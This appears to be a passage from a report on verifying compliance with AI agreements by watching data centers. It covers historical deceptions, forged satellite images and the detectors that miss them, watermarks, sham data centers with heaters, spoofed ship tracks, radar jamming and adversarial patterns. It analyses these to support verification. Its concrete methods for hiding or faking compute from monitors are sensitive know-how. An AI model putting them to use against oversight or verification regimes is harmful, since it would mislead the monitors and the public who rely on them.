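| Soviet biological weapons, from 1973 | Purpose of civilian institutes, cause of an epidemic | About 16 years to the first senior defector, 19 to the admission | Insiders, then visits; physical evidence settled the Sverdlovsk dispute |
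| Iraqi enrichment, from about 1982 | Undeclared buildings, a plant's power supply | About nine years | Inspection after a war, an insider, physical residue |
| Indian tests, 1998 | Work at a known site, official intentions | About five weeks | The tests themselves |
| Syrian reactor, from about 2001 | A building's outline, its cooling water | About six years | Photographs from inside; residue confirmed it |

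Public evidence contained clues in several of the six cases but did not first expose any of them. Insiders or internal documents helped expose all three long-running weapons programs. The U-2 is the only remote sensor in the last column, and it worked partly because the claim it tested exaggerated the number of aircraft. The claimed aircraft would have had to be parked somewhere, so photographs of the likely bases could refute the number. The other programs were hiding something real, and the photographs analysts already had were consistent with an innocent explanation.

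All six deceptions are known because they were eventually exposed. The table would not include a program that a government hid and then shut down without anyone noticing, so typical deceptions may last longer than these did. It also leaves out governments that monitors wrongly suspected. Analysts who study only successful deceptions will tend to see deception behind gaps in the evidence, as American agencies did with Iraq in 2002.

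Only the Normandy deception relied mainly on fabricated messages, and today's generative tools would make it much easier. One person with a language model could now write the reports of 27 imaginary informants, with consistent personalities and plausible mistakes. The other five governments relied mostly on real aircraft, real buildings and silence, so these tools would have helped them little.

### What applies to AI data centers

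The Iraqi and Syrian cases involved enough power and heat to be relevant to AI. Syria's reactor was designed to produce about 25 MW of heat, which buried pipes had to carry away without a visible cooling tower. At the 1.45 kW per chip in the earlier example, that is about the heat of 17,000 H100s. The substation that supplied Tarmiya could have run roughly 75,000 to 100,000 of them, depending on how much electricity the cooling used. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors can't rule out hidden sites of either size.

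These cases probably overstate how easily someone could hide a large data center today. The Syrian reactor never ran, so its cooling system never released enough heat to measure, while a working data center would warm the river day and night. Iraq built Tarmiya when satellites photographed a given place much less often. India's night work depended on knowing when a small number of satellites would pass, and several companies now sell radar images, which show the ground in darkness and through cloud. India's team could hide five weeks of work by returning its equipment to the same place each morning, but a large data center takes a year or more to build, and the unfinished building would stay in view.

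The Soviet biological program is a closer match, because its buildings had a legitimate purpose and the violation was in how people used them, as it would be at a data center that trained a forbidden model. AI is harder to monitor in one respect. Anthrax infected people along a line across Sverdlovsk, and uranium particles remained in Syria for years, but a training run leaves no such traces in the environment, and its records are on computers that the operator controls.

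India's old shafts suggest how a government might exploit this. It could build large data centers openly, obey an agreement for years and then switch them to forbidden training. Allison and Herzog describe a similar strategy among nuclear states, which the political scientist Vipin Narang calls hedging. A state develops the capability legally and postpones the decision to build a weapon. A government doing the same with data centers would not need to deceive anyone until the switch, which might require no trucks, cranes or night work. To catch it, monitors would have to be watching the chips' activity the week it happened.

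Insiders who might reveal a secret project are the best reason for optimism. A frontier AI project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, many of whom have worked abroad or for other companies. But a large staff doesn't guarantee an early leak. The Soviet Union, a closed country, kept its program secret for 16 years even though the program employed tens of thousands of people. Defectors can also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq. In the Soviet, Iraqi and Syrian cases, other evidence supported the information from insiders.

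Deceivers also learn from what monitors reveal, as India did from the American protest of 1995. Open-source groups publish far more than that protest revealed. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its full method for estimating power, so a government that wanted to mislead it would know which equipment to hide and which to add. Publishing is probably still worthwhile, because other researchers can find errors, and because Eisenhower's accurate photographs did little to help him in a public argument while they stayed secret.

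Whaley thought attackers were achieving surprise without deception less and less often because surveillance was improving faster than secrecy, though he had not counted enough battles to prove it. If the same happens with data centers, better satellites will push cheaters from hiding their facilities toward planting false explanations for them. False explanations are most likely to work if the audience already believes them. Bessent inferred from low orders for H200s that China was probably many years behind, and a Chinese government with a secret supply of chips would have good reason to keep those orders low. Someone trying to wreck an agreement could forge plans for a giant underground cluster and send them to officials in Washington who were already sure that China was cheating.

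Heuer describes another way to exploit monitors, in which a deceiver provokes several alarms about attacks it never intends to make, so that the watchers treat the next warning with more skepticism. A government could do this with data centers by moving generators and chillers to an empty warehouse, waiting for analysts to report a data center there, and inviting journalists to look inside. After two or three false reports, the analysts might hesitate to publish when they found a real data center.

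## Fabricated satellite images

Adding generators and chillers to a satellite image of an empty warehouse takes a few minutes, while moving real ones there takes trucks, crews and money. The harm an edited image does depends mainly on where it enters the chain between the satellite's camera and the analyst's screen. If it only circulates on social media, an analyst can order an image of the warehouse from a satellite company and see what is there. But if the forgery is in the company's own archive, the analyst will receive the same forgery.

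### From the sensor to the screen

A satellite's sensor measures light from the ground, and the satellite radios the measurements to a ground station. The operator corrects distortions, adds coordinates and puts the image in an archive, where customers can buy it. Map platforms such as Google Earth license images from several operators and stitch them together. News organizations publish some of the images, and social media users crop and repost them, often as screenshots that have lost the original file's data.

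To falsify satellite measurements at the source, someone would have to break into the satellite or its ground station, or stage a scene with dummy equipment for the satellite to photograph. Breaking in would probably take an intelligence service. The CyberWire points out that attackers may not need to falsify the measurements, because they can undermine confidence in real images by spreading convincing false ones.

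The operator's archive is also hard for outsiders to reach. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, companies that want government contracts must show that they control their supply chains, secure their computers and vet their customers. An insider could still get around these precautions, and a government with authority over the company might only have to ask. At least one seller is known to have supplied a false picture. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that an aerial image he had bought of Volkel Air Base, in the Netherlands, showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area (Strick, 2026, *OSINT Field Notes #13*).

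Map platforms alter images more often. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that the Russian service Yandex Maps was hiding a military facility near St Petersburg under copied squares of trees. Other providers' images showed the buildings and paved areas underneath. Strick had earlier found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on the South Korean service Naver Maps. Both edits were easy to spot because the trees repeated. Strick notes that a less repetitive edit, such as one made with generative AI, could have been harder to recognize from the image alone.

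Anyone can post a false satellite image for free, and a forger who wants it to look credible can try to get a picture agency to supply it to newsrooms.

### How image models make a scene

Mapmakers have long added fictional towns to their maps to catch people who copy them, as GIJN notes. In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and his colleagues showed that AI could similarly fabricate satellite images. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through training. The system turned the street map of a neighborhood in Tacoma, Washington, into what looked like a satellite image of Seattle or Beijing.

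Most current generators use diffusion instead. During training, the developer adds random noise to real pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text description, a map or another picture. *TerraDiT* (2026) describes a model that generates satellite scenes from text and labeled points, so the user can decide where each object goes.

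Editing a genuine image often works better for a forger than generating a whole scene. The forger marks an area and a model fills it in, so the surrounding roads, fields and buildings still match older images of the place.

Making such edits convincing takes care. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a "Real or Fake" Label* (2026) explains that a model may draw a realistic aircraft that is far too big for its runway. To avoid this, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory matched each object's real dimensions to the space where they placed it. Their paper, *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026), provides only 30 altered images, partly because making them took so much manual work. That work would still be manageable for a forger who needs only one good image.

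A forger could use an edit like this to change an estimate of AI capacity considerably, without altering the building in the image. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, which could support about 200 MW, or roughly 1.65 MW each. Copying 60 more into the image would add about 100 MW to the estimate, enough for about 69,000 H100s in the earlier example. Erasing 60 would hide the same amount of capacity.

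### False images in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and false satellite images soon followed. In the best-known case, the state-aligned *Tehran Times* posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar, the second showing the radar's protective dome shattered. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, taken on February 10, 2025. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape, but a row of cars was parked in the same positions as before, as AFP's Anuj Chopra noted in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. DW counted over 950,000 views of the post.

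Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. An analyst who concluded from the forgery that the base was intact would have been wrong. People also forge evidence of things that happened, so analysts should give an exposed fake no weight and look for other evidence.

Another fake image appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had attacked a decoy aircraft painted on the ground in Iran, and that Iran had moved its real planes elsewhere. The information warfare analyst Tal Hagin noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP found a hidden watermark from Google's AI tools in it.

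Forgers copied the names of trusted sources too. An account on X used the logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyzes satellite images, to post a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery on fire. The smoke plumes were copies of one another, all at nearly the same stage. According to DW, the company had said in February that every account under its name on X was an impostor. However, SpaceNews reports that the company itself posted a picture on X on February 28 of a burning ship at an Iranian naval base. The picture appeared to be a colorized version of a black-and-white image from the satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar. If MizarVision's statement is right, an impostor probably posted this picture too. The color was false but the ship came from a genuine picture, so a detector that correctly reported AI editing could have led people to doubt a real fire.

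Satellite pictures made up only part of the wartime forgeries. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos of all kinds in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Such forgeries predate generative AI. In 2014, Russian state television showed a fabricated image of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that some of the recent pictures also looked hand-edited.

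The forgers made careless mistakes, such as leaving the cars where they were. Nobody knows how many careful forgeries went unnoticed.

### When providers withhold genuine images

While the false images spread, genuine ones became harder to get. Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, delayed its images of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. The companies wanted to keep anyone from using their images to choose targets, and in March both told *The Washington Post* that they were not acting on government orders.

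On April 4, Planet told customers it would withhold the images indefinitely. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. AFP's *US satellite imagery firm announces blackout on Middle East war pics* (2026) adds that the restriction applied retroactively from March 9. Planet expected it to last until the end of the war.

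Customers could still buy images from other countries' companies. Hvylya, summarizing *The Economist*, reports that Airbus had published images of American bases in the Gulf as recently as March 9, and that Chinese companies were selling more images abroad. But Sam Lair, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, said the problem was how often these satellites passed over, not how sharp their images were.

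A two-week delay would hardly affect estimates of the size of a data center that takes a year or more to build, but it would matter a great deal if a picture of an overnight evacuation or an explosion at a rival's data center began to circulate during a crisis. An indefinite blackout would also stop analysts from following construction. The government that made the April request would probably be a party to any major AI agreement, so monitors would be unwise to depend on American companies alone.

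### Google Earth's image generator

On July 30, 2026, Google added a tool to the web version of Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place, type a description and get an AI-generated picture of it. Google suggested using it to visualize building plans or ancient Pompeii. The tool used Google's Nano Banana 2 model and laid the new scene over real satellite, aerial and 3D images (Fortune, 2026).

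Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked Google's AI tool for satellite images of a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border and a bombed hospital in Gaza. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that the tool refused none of these requests. NPR, Brumfiel's organization, easily made images of fires on Iran's Kharg Island, a major oil terminal. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists made an image with a false Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google withdrew the tool on July 31 and said it would work on stronger guardrails.

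One popular account on X seems to have exaggerated when it said the tool had done "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery", as quoted in Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Google said that other users never saw the generated pictures in the main version of Google Earth, so an analyst who opened the same place would still have found the genuine image. Forgers had also managed without the tool, as the *Tehran Times* picture appeared to combine Google Earth with Google's AI months before the company put them in one window.

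The tool made forgery faster and put the results in the familiar setting of Google Earth, where a screenshot looks like something a careful person has checked. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, expected the tool to make false images more common because it reduced the work to one click. Withdrawing it made forgery less convenient again, but a user can still copy a picture from Google Earth and paste it into an image generator.

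### What detectors catch

Detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a picture is genuine, can look nearly perfect when tested on fakes from the same generators as the fakes in their training data. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) trained one on a large set of satellite images, and it was 95 percent accurate. A second type of network was 87 percent accurate and mistook some genuine pictures of deserts and cloudy ocean for fakes. Such mistakes would be a problem for anyone studying data centers in the Gulf.

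The best test so far of detectors for fake satellite images comes from the Oak Ridge laboratory. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on one collection of images, then tested them on images from the same sources, on fakes from generators the detectors had not seen, and on genuine images from new sources.

| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and sources | Genuine images wrongly flagged in the last test | Fakes missed in the last test |
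|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% | 21% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% | 28% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% | 22% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% | 28% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of images each detector judged correctly. In the last test, four of the five detectors did worse because they wrongly flagged more genuine images, not because they missed more fakes. Co-Spy flagged 11 percent of genuine images from familiar sources and 46 percent from new ones. A detector may therefore mistake genuine images from a newly launched satellite for fakes.

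Even the best result in the last test leaves a lot of doubt. DINOv3-sup flagged 72 percent of fakes and 7 percent of genuine images, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 10. The ratio combines with what the analyst believed beforehand:

odds of a fake after a flag = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A flag from the test raises the odds that a picture is fake about tenfold. If one picture in 100 is fake, a flagged picture still has only a 9 percent chance of being fake. If half are fake, as might be true of dramatic wartime pictures from unknown accounts, a flagged picture has a 91 percent chance of being fake, and one that passes the test still has a 23 percent chance.

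Detectors do much worse on ordinary photographs that have circulated publicly. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media. Ten specialized detectors caught 28 percent of them on average and wrongly flagged 12 percent of genuine photographs. General-purpose AI models did better, catching 52 percent with 6 percent false alarms, partly because they could use information about events. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign burning on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. Such information would not help in checking images of a secret data center.

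One picture in the collection came from a compliance dispute. Somebody had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. A party to an AI agreement could edit out a row of chillers in the same way.

New generators quickly make detectors obsolete. *Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that some detectors with nearly perfect scores on older tests got as little as 0.12 percent right on pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors also did worse on pictures from Nano Banana 2, the model behind the Google Earth tool. Wang and colleagues' own detector improved from 20 to 73 percent on another new model's pictures after it was given ten of them, but a forger with a private model would withhold such examples.

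Analysts also want to know which part of an edited satellite image is false, since the rest may be useful evidence. Oak Ridge scored programs on how well they marked the altered pixels, with 1 as a perfect score. One program got 0.95 on the collection it had trained on but 0.27 on Oak Ridge's pictures. When the researchers trained it on Oak Ridge's pictures instead, it got 0.80 on those but 0.41 on the other collection, whose fakes came from different editing tools.

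### Watermarks and signed records

SynthID is an invisible mark that Google's AI tools put into the pictures they make or edit. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark in a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital was still readable after users had shared screenshots on Reddit and X. The mark also survived in the picture of the painted aircraft.

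Google tells people to check for the mark by asking its chatbot, Gemini, which has been less reliable than the mark. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a photograph that the White House had altered. Gemini first found signs of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, then said Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that when a user uploaded several files to one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the later ones. Google said by July 16 that it had fixed the problem. Two weeks later, it was offering the same check as a safeguard for its Google Earth tool.

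Even a working check would have limits. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that SynthID shows whether Google's tools made or edited a file. OpenAI joined the scheme in May 2026, but a forger can use a model that adds no watermark, so the absence of one is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. A watermark doesn't prove that the scene is false, either. A government could try to discredit a genuine picture of its data center by making a trivial change in Google's editor and circulating the watermarked copy.

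A signed capture record identifies genuine images instead of fake ones. The satellite company calculates a short code from the image file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The record could also cover the time, place and sensor, details that established companies already send to customers along with the image's chain of custody.

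The signature would prove little about what happened to an image before the company signed it, so it would not have exposed the Volkel picture if the seller had signed it. Signing images aboard the satellite would leave fewer opportunities for tampering but would not help against dummy chillers on the ground. Most people also see these pictures as screenshots, which the signature would not match. Geoawesome says cryptographic provenance "could help", while image analysts can already compare images with other collections.

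Even if an image is unsigned, analysts can check whether its stated origin is possible. Satellite orbits are public, so if a caption names a satellite and a time, an analyst can calculate whether the satellite was over the place then. This catches forgers who invent the details, but a careful forger can look up the same orbits and choose a plausible time.

### Checking Niamey airport

The most reliable check is to compare the picture with one of known origin. On January 29, 2026, militants attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and pictures circulated online that appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport the same day, and the company's analysts found that the ground features in its image didn't match those in the circulating one. Stephen Wood, who runs Vantor's news bureau, told SpaceNews that the circulating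 image "was not even the right airport".

The wrong airport layout was stronger evidence of forgery than the absence of fire in the genuine image, because a fire can start or go out between two photographs taken on the same day, while an airport's layout stays the same. An archive image from the previous month, perhaps free on a map platform, would also have exposed the wrong layout. If the forger had added smoke to the terminal in a real picture of Niamey, Vantor would have needed its same-day image to look for burn marks.

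An analyst could check a suspicious picture of a data center in much the same way. Old images would show whether the roads and neighboring buildings are accurate. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images would show whether the main building exists, since even a 10 MW data center of 2,000 square meters covers about 20 of their pixels. They would not show whether the chillers are real, because a large chiller fills less than half of one pixel. Radar could help confirm that metal equipment sits beside the building, but counting the fans would take a new, high-resolution optical image, ideally from a company in another country.

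Buying a satellite image to check a fake might cost from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, while the fake cost nothing to make. Checking a hundred fakes could cost from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand dollars. Analysts would do better to ignore pictures with no identifiable source unless something else supports the claim.

### Who the fakes would fool

Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises the more worrying possibility that a government could ask image companies or map platforms under its influence to alter a picture of a new missile silo so that it no longer looks suspicious. Korda thought this "won't fool another country's military intelligence" but could seriously weaken public analysts, who rely heavily on platforms like Google Earth.

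Korda is probably right about countries with good satellites of their own, because an altered tile on a commercial map never enters the set of images their analysts use. He is less clearly right about countries that depend on commercial images, although buying a satellite is getting cheaper. Geoawesome reports that the satellite company Satellogic agreed to transfer one already in orbit to an unnamed defense customer for $12 million. Images also reach people in government who aren't intelligence analysts. A legislator may see a viral image of a secret data center days before anyone briefs them on it, just as Karber's warhead numbers reached Congress before the rebuttal.

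The danger to public analysts depends on their task. Epoch AI has used Airbus images to study known data centers, so a fake on social media shouldn't affect its counts. In that case, the fake mostly harms the audience, which may stop believing genuine images. Korda and Godin both expect governments to exploit that distrust.

Searching for unknown sites is much more vulnerable. Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi because they noticed cleared land on Google Earth. If someone had edited convincing trees over the clearing, the researchers would have had no reason to buy another image. Few people check an ordinary image of a forest the way they would check a surprising image of a secret base. Korda notes that blurred sites attract attention, as when Yandex revealed the locations of more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey in 2018 by blurring them, but a good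 AI-generated forest would not.

Analysts could partly close this gap by routinely comparing map platforms with Sentinel-2 images, using software that flags any place where one shows forest and the other shows a building. The software would also flag outdated maps, so people would have to review the results. But to hide a large site from this check, a government would have to falsify a European public archive as well as the commercial map.

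## False signals and physical decoys

Comparing a map with a public satellite archive can expose an edited image but not a decoy building, because the image of the building is genuine. A deceiver can also send false radio signals that make an untampered receiver record a ship that isn't there, or paint a pattern that makes image-recognition software overlook a real object.

### Decoy tanks in Kosovo

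Armies still use decoys like the dummy camps of 1944. Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted silhouettes of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. It is hard to find out how often such tricks work, but the 1999 Kosovo war is a useful case because investigators could examine the ground afterward.

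NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Yugoslav soldiers made false guns out of logs and old truck wheels. They also made a false bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across a river 300 yards upstream of a real one, and NATO pilots bombed it many times. One of those pilots, writing for NDU Press (2019), reported seeing more and more decoys as the war went on. Afterward, estimates of how much army equipment NATO had hit differed enormously.

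| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

For the NATO review, 200 people checked the pilots' reports and accepted a hit only if another source, such as cockpit video or drone pictures, supported it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). *Newsweek* used a draft report by a smaller team that searched the bombed sites for wrecks. *Newsweek*'s figure of 14 counts only tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) points out that the team also found 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, so the comparable figure is 26.

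Pilots had claimed 181 tank hits, *Newsweek* said in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NATO confirmed 93, could not confirm 60 and classified nine as decoys, according to The Independent. The remaining 19 were probably repeat hits on the same vehicles. The nine decoys made up only 5 percent of the claims, but the true share was probably higher because some of the 60 unconfirmed hits may also have been on decoys. Asking for a second source gave little protection, since a video of a bomb destroying a wooden tank seems to confirm the pilot's claim.

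Most of the argument was about missing wrecks. The Air Force's defenders said that the Yugoslavs had towed damaged tanks away on about a hundred heavy transporters before investigators arrived in July. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organization RAND, counters that the Yugoslav army had few such transporters, that the investigators saw no drag marks, and that the departing troops had plenty of undamaged equipment. RAND's argument is stronger, and the true number is probably closer to 26 than to 93. But it is easy to read too much into an absence of wrecks. *Liberation Of Kosovo*, an article in The Independent, describes a 400-mile tour of heavily bombed country on which the reporter saw only trucks and a jeep, although at least 26 wrecked tanks and guns were there.

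Yugoslavia's own declarations don't match what investigators found. Under a regional arms control agreement, it reported 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a loss of nine, but investigators had found 14 destroyed. It reported losing one self-propelled gun, but investigators had found 12 destroyed. Either Yugoslavia had replaced some vehicles, some were outside the agreement, or the declarations were false. Monitors could face the same problem when comparing a government's declared chips with its known purchases.

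A decoy tank has to fool a pilot for a minute or two from around 15,000 feet, but a fake data center would have to fool analysts who can photograph it every month for years and compare it with real ones. However, analysts may never be able to inspect a rival's data center in person, as investigators in Kosovo eventually could with the wrecks.

### The cost of a sham data center

A government could build a decoy 100 MW AI data center, including the cooling plant and substation, for about $1.2 billion by leaving out the servers and network equipment, which satellites can't see. Epoch AI estimates that a real AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and network equipment and $12 billion on the building, land and utility connections. A real 100 MW site would therefore cost about $3.8 billion.

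Ordinary photographs of this site would look right, but thermal images would show cold chillers. To fix that, the government could fill the halls with electric heaters. Running them at full load for a year would use:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh = 876 GWh

At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $70 million. Running the cooling plant would add 20 to 40 percent. The government could reduce the cost by running the heaters at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the average Epoch AI expects at real sites.

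A cheaper decoy would be an empty shell with hollow chiller casings beside it. The table uses an unsourced assumption that this would cost a tenth as much to build as a working facility. It omits the heaters, which should cost little compared with the rest.

| Site | Construction | Servers and network | A year's electricity | Total | What could expose a sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data center | $1,200 million | $2,600 million | $70 million | $3,870 million | |
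| Working building with heaters | $1,200 million | None | $70 million | $1,270 million | Missing chip purchases, insiders, inspectors |
| Empty shell with dummy equipment | $120 million | None | None | $120 million | Also thermal images and electricity records |

So a convincing sham costs about a third as much as the real thing, and a crude one perhaps 3 percent. But a single sham of either kind would not change the apparent balance between countries much. A 100 MW site could hold 69,000 H100s, about 0.3 percent of the computing capacity that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Faking a million H100s would take 14 or 15 sites and cost about $18 billion with heaters or $1.7 billion without.

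A government could make a data center look more powerful by spreading a rumor about the chips inside. If analysts believed that the site had B200s instead of H100s, their estimate of its capacity would rise by more than two thirds without any further construction.

A government that can't buy enough advanced chips could let analysts assume that its half-empty data centers are full, and so might not need to build decoys.

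### Reasons to look stronger or weaker

A government might exaggerate its AI program to attract investors and researchers, or to persuade Washington that export controls have failed and aren't worth keeping. It might also build a sham data center so that it can offer to close it in negotiations, giving up little. But a rival might believe the display and speed up its own program, as the United States did after the Soviet bomber display of 1955.

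Governments with real strength can show it off more cheaply. Igor Morić, a Princeton researcher, told Scientific American that Russia left a new bomber outdoors long enough for American satellites to get clear images of it.

Appearing to have less computing capacity than it does would help a government avoid export controls or seem to stay below a compute threshold. It could make a finished building look unfinished, put the cooling plant indoors, or build beside a steelworks so that the heat from the site would be easier to explain. If an agreement set a threshold, governments would have more reason to hide capacity than to exaggerate it, so sham sites that exaggerate capacity are more likely before an agreement than after one.

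The exception is a sham that protects a real site. Suppose inspectors may visit two suspicious sites a year, and a government builds nine empty shells that look like its one secret data center. The inspectors would have a 20 percent chance of visiting the real one in a given year. Under the table's assumption, the nine shells would cost about $1.1 billion, less than a third of the price of the real site. Yugoslavia's decoys similarly drew bombs that might have hit real tanks.

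### Warships that were somewhere else

International rules require large ships to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system for preventing collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up these messages, and public websites map them. Analysts use the maps to follow trade, smuggling and navies, but the receivers can't verify the reported positions.

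Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the data analyst Bjorn Bergman uncovered many forged vessel tracks. He and his colleagues first noticed sailboats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic whose signals had supposedly reached antennas on shore, which normally have a range of about 60 miles. The boats came from simulated races on a website, and somebody had fed their invented positions into a public AIS site.

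A Swedish newspaper reported that AIS data had shown nine Swedish navy ships on maneuvers in February 2021, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. AIS messages contain much more than a position, and Bergman found a pattern in the false messages that genuine ones lacked. He searched a global database for it and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all American or European. His article doesn't describe the pattern, which makes it harder for the forger to remove.

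Bergman checked the result against free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites. He could match images to false tracks of 15 ships from seven countries, and none of the ships was where its track put it. When the same ships' tracks looked normal, the images showed the ships in the right places. This was a good test, partly because it included the normal tracks. But even with 15 out of 15 correct, the pattern could still be wrong up to about 18 percent of the time, so a few of the other suspected tracks may have been real.

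One of the ships was the *Bruce C. Heezen*, an American survey vessel 100 meters long. The radar image showed two much smaller Norwegian trawlers nearby but no survey ship. The false track then showed the ship entering the Baltic on September 23, 2020, but a genuine signal placed it off Virginia four days later, too soon for it to have crossed the Atlantic.

The most dangerous forgery came in June 2021, when AIS falsely showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, about 300 km away. A few days later the *Defender* did sail past Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* suggests that the false track may have been mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile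 intent. Bergman did not establish who made the track.

On November 22, 2026, some tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker called the *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", apparently sailing past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), the ship probably doesn't exist. It had no permanent ship number or earlier voyages, and several other tracking services had no record of it. Some analysts thought Iran was showing how much confusion it could cause.

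A real ship can also report a false position. Hastings, Hasani and Goh (2026), in *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*, followed a tanker whose signal placed it off southern China, while a satellite image showed that it had never left its original location.

False tracks would hardly affect estimates of a data center's size, because data centers don't move, but they could mislead analysts about its supplies. Heavy power equipment often travels by sea and chips by air, and aircraft broadcast their positions much as ships do. A smuggler could make a cargo appear to go to one port while it went to another. A government with a secret cluster on the seabed could use false tracks to conceal visits by its repair ships. Analysts can check a suspicious track against a radar image or the ship's other radio transmissions. The company HawkEye 360 has 30 satellites that locate such transmissions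 and pass over most places about once an hour.

### Jammed navigation and radar

A ship or aircraft may report a false position by accident. Jamming drowns out the signals from GPS and similar satellites, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so an honest crew may broadcast the wrong position. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming affects the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz. A wrong position there is therefore weak evidence that the crew is hiding something.

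Jamming can also affect radar imaging satellites. Europe's Sentinel-1 sends radio pulses at 5.405 gigahertz and records the echoes. A strong transmitter near that frequency can leave colored strips across the image that hide the ground. Such strips appeared over Sevastopol in November 2023, and Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* attributed them to Russian jamming. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* expressed less certainty that the satellite was the target.

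The doubt is reasonable, because Swedish coastal radars also leave marks in Sentinel-1 images. Janes published an image that shows them at regular intervals along the coast. Because such interference is visible, jamming is also a poor way to hide a data center. It would leave a strip across a free public image, showing analysts roughly where the transmitter was, and they could then order an ordinary photograph of the place. GPS jamming is also becoming easier to find. Pultarova (2026), in *It's quite a bit more than we expected*, describes an experimental satellite that mapped it from orbit across Europe and the Middle East for the first time.

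A more sophisticated transmitter would send back altered echoes, so that the radar image showed objects that weren't there. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) cites several studies of this, including one on faking large scenes for satellite radar. An analyst would be less likely to suspect a false building than a colored strip. But the transmitter wouldn't affect an optical camera, so one clear photograph from another satellite would show an empty field.

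### Patterns that fool software

Painted patterns can deceive people as well as programs. Russia has painted warships to make them harder to recognize in satellite images. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* reports that the paint had no effect on a program that identifies ships in radar images, because radar doesn't record color.

Patterns aimed at software exploit the way image-recognition programs learn. Such a program learns which combinations of pixels tend to go with an object, including some that mean nothing to a person. Someone who can test many patterns against the program, or a similar one, can search for a pattern that makes it miss the object or misidentify it.

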